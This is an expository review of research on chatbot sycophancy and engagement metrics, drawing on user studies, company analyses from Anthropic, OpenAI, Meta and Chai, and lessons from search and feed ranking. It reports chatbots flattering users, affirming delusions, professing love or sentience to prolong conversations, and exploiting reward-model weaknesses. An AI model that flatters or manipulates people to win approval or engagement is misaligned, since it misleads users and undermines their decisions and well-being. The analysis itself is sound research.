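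Some users notice flattery outside experiments. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from July to December 2025. Some people tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or asked it again with a different slant and saw the answer reverse. One person believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then gave it up after realising that the praise was indiscriminate.

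Most of these methods rely on a comparison that ordinary use doesn't provide. A participant in an A/B test sees one version and usually asks a question once.

Users who recognise the flattery don't always resent it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some of the people who welcomed it were isolated or dealing with trauma, and several compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some therapists offer. These percentages are rough because they are based on lists of emotional words, which are likely to misclassify sarcasm. They also don't show how common either reaction is among ChatGPT's users, because the researchers searched for posts with terms related to sycophancy and the period included the dispute over GPT-5's colder tone.

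Resentment may also have little effect on a company's metrics. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for making the chatbot less agreeable. Other users said that they skipped the compliments, and some moved to a competitor, but only those who moved would lower retention.

Tone may affect whether flattery seems sincere. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because people found the agreement inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar effect in the written quarrels. With plain wording, approving replies scored 0.61 points higher than disapproving ones on moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity). This advantage almost disappeared with warm, informal wording, but the confidence interval for the change just reached zero. Warmth also did not significantly alter how much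 approval raised quality ratings or the wish to return.

This may help explain why people complained about HH after its launch in April 2025. Lavish praise in an intimate tone is easier to recognise as flattery than a calm answer that agrees with the user and leaves out the objections. If so, a company that responds to complaints by toning down the compliments may remove the flattery people notice but keep the agreement that influences their decisions.

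### Three weeks of flattery

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show whether people tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where people might make bad decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because agreement is most likely to do harm there.

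The advantage of flattery lasted throughout the three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to follow the advice than people with the neutral or challenging one. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also grew faster than in the neutral group, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. OpenAI blamed its April failure partly on too much attention to short-term feedback, but on this evidence, asking users for ratings after three weeks instead of one day would still have favoured the flattering version.

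The harms were small, and a chatbot company would not normally measure them. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. But they did not spend measurably less time with others, were no less intellectually humble than the neutral group, and had about the same emotional well-being.

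The experiment provides little evidence about retention, because the researchers paid people to come back. Participants received up to $10 extra for completing all 12 conversations, and about 84% of those with a chatbot did so, with no significant difference between the three chatbots. In ordinary use, a bored or irritated user can switch to another chatbot within a minute. Cheng and colleagues measured people's wish to return, which is closer to retention. But they asked about it in a survey minutes after the conversation, and people often intend to use an app again and then forget about it.

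The result could change in either direction over months. Users might learn to discount the praise, as some people on Reddit have, or trace a harm such as a lost friend or a failed business to the chatbot's bad advice. They might instead become more attached to the chatbot, particularly if it remembers them, and lose patience with people who disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off.

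Experiments of this size also can't show what happens to a small vulnerable group. With 1,364 people in four groups, each group has about 340 members. If 2% were as vulnerable as the minority in Williams and colleagues' simulation, that would be about seven people. Even if the sycophantic chatbot seriously harmed all seven, the averages would hardly change. Researchers also have good ethical reasons to avoid causing such harm. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, and told participants afterwards that the chatbot's opinion of them had been part of the experiment.

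## What companies' data from deployed chatbots show

Companies hold records of millions of conversations, so they can study rare problems that small experiments miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have published analyses of such records, and Meta and a smaller company, Chai Research, have published results from their A/B tests. In Anthropic's data, conversations that could mislead users got better ratings than average. But records of ordinary use rarely establish cause and effect, and the companies chose which results to publish.

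### Conversations that could mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot for consumers. (Sharma also led the 2023 work on the preference data behind Claude 2.) They looked for three kinds of risk, which they call disempowerment potential:

- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.
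- **Distorted value judgments:** a user might rely on Claude to decide whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** a user might send a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people reviewed the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

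A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. When beliefs were at risk, Claude had seldom invented something and had more often agreed with what the user already thought.

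The risk also depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. An average over all of Claude's users therefore mostly reflects conversations where this kind of harm is unlikely.

The rates are approximate because the models that graded the conversations make mistakes. Opus came within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe". Even a small error rate can greatly distort estimates of rare problems. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and if the system graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The first screening also missed slightly more than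 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

### How users rated them

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same grading to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in risky conversations with the share in all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote.

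| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs | above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted value judgments | above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of distorted actions | above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | above average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgments that weren't their own | well below average |
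| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | well below average |

Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across topics, which suggests that topic alone doesn't explain the higher ratings for risky conversations. Topic could still affect ratings, because someone whose code doesn't run has a clear reason to press thumbs-down, while someone talking about a marriage may be more forgiving.

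Other explanations remain possible. A person who trusts Claude completely may hand over decisions to it and also rate it generously. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may have liked some other part, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, and the sycophantic one still did better in personal conversations. That makes it more plausible that the validation itself raised the ratings. But in the decision experiment with the more flattering chatbot, the extra flattery slightly lowered ratings, which is a reason for doubt.

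The people who rate conversations are also self-selected, so the data can't show what Claude's users in general prefer. This matters less for predicting the result of an A/B test that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because those ratings would come from the same kind of people.

Even a modest preference for risky conversations among raters could decide an A/B test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of ordinary conversations and 85% of risky ones, and that the risky behaviour causes the difference. A new version that doubles the share of risky conversations from 5% to 10% would then raise the thumbs-up rate by 0.25 percentage points. With 500,000 rated conversations in each arm, this is about three standard errors, so the company would see a statistically significant improvement.

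### When users recognise the harm

The two low results in the table show that ratings can reflect harm. Some users wrote that they had instantly regretted a message, or that "it wasn't me". But the ratings are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs for finding these cases, and people who regret following Claude's advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

False beliefs are harder for users to recognise. Some users who had adopted conspiracy theories had also acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed belief rather than regret, and their ratings were above average. The company could therefore use the thumbs data to detect only some of the mistakes that users had noticed.

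Conversation data can also miss harm that users recognize only later. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, only 0.018% showed that a user had already acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for such harm a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message a week later may not return to the conversation to say so.

The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The increase came soon after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the new models may not have caused it. As chatbots make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. A company that compares this year's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with last year's could mistake a shift in which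 conversations get rated for a change in the chatbot. Running both versions of the chatbot at the same time largely avoids this problem.

### A preference model that was neutral

Anthropic can train Claude using a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons between responses) instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, also gave higher scores to the answers raters appeared to prefer.

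The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering, for instance because the user asked to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often led a model deliberately given bad instructions to produce such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest, first from small sets and then from larger ones. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured them.

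This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but training on such a model would do little to remove the behaviour, and the behaviour could still score better in an A/B test based on users' ratings. The result is also rough, because the conversations were artificial and the grading model sometimes treated the same advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

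### Love, sentience and long conversations

Thumbs ratings give little information about how long people talk. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied conversation length in 19 extreme cases. The logs came from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or those people's relatives, rather than from a company. They contain 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o. Every log showed signs of delusional thinking, such as users believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel.

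A language model labelled each message with any of 28 codes that applied, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. Moore and colleagues estimated that more than twice as many messages followed when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. More messages also followed when the chatbot implied that it was sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told the user that their ideas had grand significance.

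It is tempting to conclude that declarations of love keep people talking. But the statistics can't separate this from the opposite explanation, that people grow attached during long conversations. The researchers adjusted for each message's relative position in its conversation. If a conversation has $N$ messages and a fraction $P$ of them have already passed, the number remaining is

$$R = N(1-P).$$

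For messages at the same relative position, $R$ therefore differs only because $N$, the length of the whole conversation, differs. A message halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10 after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. If love usually takes 50 messages to develop, it will usually appear only in longer conversations, even if it doesn't prolong them.

The evidence that some emotional tactics lengthen conversations is better, because De Freitas and colleagues assigned manipulative farewells at random. But their participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, while some people in these logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months.

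The language model's labels are also uncertain. Overall, they matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample, but for exaggerated abilities the agreement was hardly better than chance. Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained what they count as sycophancy, but their definition includes summarising what the user had said, which may be common in harmless conversations too.

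A company could make the missing comparison with its own records. It could also check whether a new version made romantic declarations more often and whether its users then talked for longer. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, who currently depend on volunteers for data.

### Heavy use and well-being

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, summarises two studies of ordinary adult users. OpenAI ran automated classifiers on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and compared the results with surveys. MIT ran a four-week randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT.

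The vast majority of ChatGPT conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. These signs were common only among a small group of heavy users of voice mode, who were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI warns that use concentrated in such a small group may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform. Likewise, a change that mainly affects this group may not be noticeable in the average lift in an A/B test.

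In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes. MIT randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

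The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A company that discouraged personal conversations to protect people might therefore miss much of the problem.

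The studies have other limits. They relied on people's own reports of their feelings, covered only English conversations with US users, and had not been peer-reviewed when OpenAI published the summary. Still, five weeks before HH reached all ChatGPT users, it had published evidence that more use did not necessarily mean greater well-being.

### Rewarding the chatbot for getting a reply

Chai Research had already shown that a company can make a chatbot more engaging by training on user behaviour. Its app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) treat engagement and entertainment as the goal for such chatbots, rather than as proxies for some other benefit.

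Their method needed no human annotators. In a conversation with $N$ chatbot responses, response $i$ received the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of further messages the user must send for a response to count as engaging. With $K=1$, a response counted as a success if the user replied at all. In a conversation with 20 responses, the first 19 were successes and the last was a failure. A reward model learned to predict these labels. In some tests it also learned to avoid responses that users had asked the chatbot to regenerate. For each new message, the chatbot then wrote several candidate responses, typically four, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

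The method worked by the company's own measures. In A/B tests, it increased mean conversation length by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%. A line fitted to the results of several experiments implies that each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

The retention result answers one objection to using conversation length, that a chatbot can lengthen conversations by wasting people's time. If the new chatbot had done only that, more users might have left. Instead, more came back during a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. But only versions that beat the previous best on conversation length went on to this test, so it excluded any version that shortened conversations but would have brought more people back. The paper therefore doesn't show how often the two measures disagree.

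The labels also reward behaviour that users may dislike. They count an angry reply as a success and a satisfying goodbye as a failure, because the goodbye ends the conversation. The unfinished remark that kept De Freitas and colleagues' participants talking would have scored very well. In their later audit, however, Chai's companions answered farewells manipulatively less often than those on the other four apps where this happened. Chai's models may have changed by then, so the low rate isn't evidence that the 2023 method was harmless. But it suggests that a company's public enthusiasm for engagement doesn't reliably predict how its chatbot treats people who want to leave.

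Irvine and colleagues didn't measure loneliness or dependence, or ask users whether they were glad to have talked for longer. If a user returns to an entertainment chatbot after a month, that may be reasonable evidence that they enjoy it, but it is weaker evidence when the user relies on a character as their main source of emotional support.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta's character chatbots provide a longer and more detailed record. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, of which the last eight went to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of those eight raised both engagement breadth (how often people used the chatbot) and depth (how much active users did) in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The paper discusses three versions in particular:

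| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Some of the improvements probably benefited users. Between V2 and V8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The chatbots also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests. Version V9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and V10 added images that the chatbot sent unprompted. Flattery does not explain why someone would open the app more often to make pictures with a character.

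Other changes are more ambiguous. Over the 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues present both changes as improvements, and they may be, but a chatbot that stopped questioning users' bad plans would also seem more positive and less preachy.

Outsiders can't tell from the published numbers whether V11's users wrote more because the chatbot was a better conversation partner or because it agreed with them more. The published list of main response metrics covers length, lists, emojis, sentiment, refusals, formatting, repetitive phrases and instruction following, but neither sycophancy nor emotional dependence. Meta also ran automated safety checks and had people try to provoke unsafe responses before each launch, and it may have measured sycophancy without publishing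 the results.

### Why V12 failed

The A/B test of V12 revealed an error in the scores from Meta's own reward models. Before each launch, Meta calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's on the same prompts. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. V12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from public users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. V12 did not raise engagement in the A/B test with public users.

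Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. (Another passage of the paper gives the limit as 70%.) Setting an upper limit fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about strict selection on an imperfect measure. The evidence for the exact limit is thin, since only one of the eight public versions failed.

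The limit also protects the company's engagement metric more than its users. V12 was a problem for Meta because it failed to raise engagement. A form of flattery that raised engagement would have passed the A/B test.

It can be hard to trace an increase in engagement to a habit of the chatbot. Emoji use, for example, rose sharply in both V11 and V12, but V11 had one of the largest gains in depth and V12 had a loss. Meta's researchers counted emojis in every version, which let them decide that V12 used too many and reduce them in later versions.

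A chatbot can keep a habit even when training no longer rewards it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so using emojis couldn't increase the chatbot's reward. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. Flattery in old conversations might persist in the same way, even if it didn't increase the reward.

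### Thumbs-up for a flattering goodbye

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a response, such as by continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals mostly agreed with the preferences of trained annotators. But on closer examination, Nie and colleagues found several biases in the models that a chatbot could exploit.

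Users give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's thanks and good wishes at the end of a chat. A model trained on these ratings can learn that such flattery earns approval at any time. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues, at the same company as Nie's team, saw a similar effect when a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions began to say goodbye too often.

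The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If a user was already happy, the models scored the next response highly whether or not it was good. The balance of positive and negative feedback varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict ratings fairly well from the activity alone.

The last of these biases could also distort an A/B test. Suppose users give a thumbs-up in 90% of their ratings of romantic role-play and 60% of their ratings of image generation, and a new version steers more users towards romantic role-play. Its overall approval rate would rise even if the quality of both stayed the same. Comparing the versions within each activity could reveal this, but not whether the extra role-play was good for the users steered towards it.

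## What recommender systems learned from the same metrics

Meta had trouble with engagement metrics on Facebook years before it tested chatbots. So did other companies that run search engines or recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees. They found that people sometimes search, click or comment more when a product gets worse. Some of their experiments ran much longer than Meta's one-week chatbot tests, and one lasted two years.

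### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine once gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug was a great success by their goals.

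People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

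A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied and come back. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they can rise because people are struggling or fall because people have given up.

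With invented numbers, a broken search engine might do this:

| | Working | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.5 |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.4 |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22.8 |

With the bug, queries per user rise by 14% and sessions per user fall by 5%, so a company that looked only at total queries would keep the bug.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for judging its experiments. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, it weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. Kohavi and colleagues would ideally also minimise queries per task, provided the user completes the task. But a log of queries doesn't show where one task ends and the next begins, or whether the user succeeded.

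The 2012 paper doesn't report how sessions per user changed during the buggy experiment, so it's unclear whether the new metric would have caught the bug. People who use a search engine out of habit may take weeks to switch. Linden (2012), commenting on the paper, recalls a similar delay at Amazon. Pop-up ads won A/B tests there because they raised revenue at first, and they stayed on the site for months until the company could show that they reduced revenue and customers' happiness in the long run.

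### YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

YouTube has changed its measure of success twice. A click shows only that a title and thumbnail looked promising. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another of people talking about it in their bedrooms. Each video that disappoints the fan still adds a click, much as each failed search added a query at Bing.

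In 2012 YouTube began to account for how long people watched each video, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it believed viewers were getting more value. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, write that the switch increased retention in the long term, but the YouTube post they cite doesn't mention an increase in retention.

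People can also watch for a long time and regret it, like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model whose impulsive side keeps them scrolling. YouTube therefore started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Since most people don't answer, a model predicts the rating each viewer would have given, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers that were kept out of the training data.

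Surveys don't help when the viewer is wrong about the facts. YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, it uses human evaluators, who follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or harmful. A model extends their judgments to all of YouTube, and the company recommends those videos less. After it began doing this in 2019, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

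Recommending worse videos less often doesn't necessarily reduce use. YouTube says that after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier account that appears to describe the same change. In that account, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group.

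Companies typically decide launches with experiments that last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A test that short would probably have counted against YouTube's demotion. The Netflix tests suggest that such reversals are uncommon, but the demotion relied on a signal of content quality, one of the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues' experts named.

### Meaningful social interactions

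In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) describes the aim as getting people to interact more with each other and spend less time consuming media alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result but to find it more valuable.

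Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, whether it was kind or insulting. Facebook then multiplied these points by factors that depended on how the people involved were connected.

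In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Yet when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage attracted comments and were producing more of it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase negative posts from half of its output to 80%.

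Other internal evidence was more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Facebook compared people who had the new ranking with a group that kept the old one. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the complaints. The summer surveys could reflect other changes in the feed. The comparison with the old ranking avoids that problem, but it misses any harm that affects both groups. If the Polish party posts more insults because of the new ranking, its followers see them whichever ranking they have, so the experiment underestimates the new ranking's effect.

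Facebook gave extra weight to posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares, and staff later proposed removing it. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 the company made the change for civic and health information. According to a memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but wouldn't launch it if it substantially reduced the score for meaningful social interactions. By then Facebook was protecting the score, even though its own researchers had shown how it rewarded anger.

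### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were "good" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) reports that posts seen by many people were more likely to be considered bad. A team trained a model to predict users' answers and moved the worst posts down in people's feeds.

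The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion of a larger set of posts. This left more of the objectionable content visible, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman told the newspaper that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

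Bing used sessions per user to guard against changes that made the product worse. At Facebook, the same metric made a change look harmful even though the team thought it had improved the feed. A person who gets bad search results has no reason to want more of them, but someone angered by a post may well come back to see the replies. Return visits are therefore better evidence of quality when people come for help with a task than when the content can provoke them into returning.

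The experiment doesn't show that the first version was better for the people who used it, because a false story about a politician can be bad for the world and still entertain the reader. Roose and colleagues also don't say how much sessions fell or how long the test lasted. If the test ran for only a few weeks, sessions might have recovered later, as watch time did on YouTube.

Companies disagree about whether objectionable content attracts more engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to the limit of what Facebook allows, the more people engage with it, even if they say afterwards that they disliked it. YouTube says it has no evidence that such videos are more engaging on average, and notes that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than others. Both could be right, because a ranking algorithm doesn't pick average items. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal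 Facebook analysis in which the problem was worst among the 1–2% of posts with the greatest reach.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers have tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 surveys.

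The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation of participants' average answers about the recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
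| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the algorithm, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. A company that judged the algorithm by time spent would have had no sign that it was choosing political tweets people didn't want.

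Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It contained less anger, sadness and hostility than the algorithm's feed and made people happier.

The drawback was that the new feed became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Even when people choose deliberately what to read, they can still choose tweets that confirm their views.

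Each of about twenty tweets could get only one of three scores, so many tied, and the simulation had broken those ties at random. A small change, ranking the less hostile of two tied tweets higher, substantially reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side.

Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it as often. The feed also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm. This sample may have missed polite tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

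A newer two-month experiment, covering about 20 million posts, compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. This suggests that companies can sometimes reduce hostility without making a feed dull, although people may enjoy a feed and still open it less often.

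### Signals that improve on engagement

Dropping engagement without replacing it doesn't work well. In February 2018, Facebook turned off its ranking almost completely for 0.05% of users. According to a leaked report quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, but revenue rose. Revenue had also risen at Bing when the product got worse. But unlike queries at Bing, engagement at Facebook fell along with the quality of the feed, so it reflected something people valued.

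Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, to discuss what could supplement engagement in ranking content. Much of what they report comes from the participants' experience or from leaked Facebook documents, and outsiders can't check all of it. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more often than a chronological feed. When Facebook and Instagram gave people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

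The participants generally believed that adding quality scores could raise retention further. An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. For example, a model might estimate how likely a post is to be clickbait.

The best public evidence comes from an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The scores for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads made the most difference. After a month, users without these scores were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. As with YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos, the better product did worse at first but better later. In both cases, people had time to find out that the links and videos were disappointing.

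The evidence on surveys is weaker. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that asking users what they want can increase retention, but they acknowledge later in the paper that there is no clear public evidence for this. One platform reported a correlation of typically about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers.

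The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four, which is why YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" alongside a single negative option. But even a crude survey can improve a feed. When Facebook added predicted answers about whether political posts were "worth your time" to its feed ranking, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

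Platforms can also look at who engages with a post. Facebook found in 2020 that comments popular with people of differing politics tended to be more respectful and helpful than those popular with only one side. Many people approve of attacks on their opponents, but those opponents usually don't, so a comment that flatters one group is less likely to win approval from both.

### From feeds to chatbots

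Feeds and chatbots both learn from what people do, but training a feed only changes which existing items it picks, while training a chatbot changes what it writes. A chatbot can therefore flatter one person more than a feed can. If a user thinks their plan for a café is brilliant, a feed might find a cheerful video about opening one, but a chatbot can praise that particular plan, and its developers can train it on the user's reaction.

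This also makes quality scores harder to use. YouTube can have evaluators judge a video once and apply the result to millions of viewers. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so no other users can rate it, and the company can't check whether people who disagree both approve of it. A company can have another model grade every reply, but that did not reliably prevent manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The quality of a reply also depends on the reader, since advice to trust your instincts may be fine for someone choosing a sofa but dangerous for someone who hears voices.

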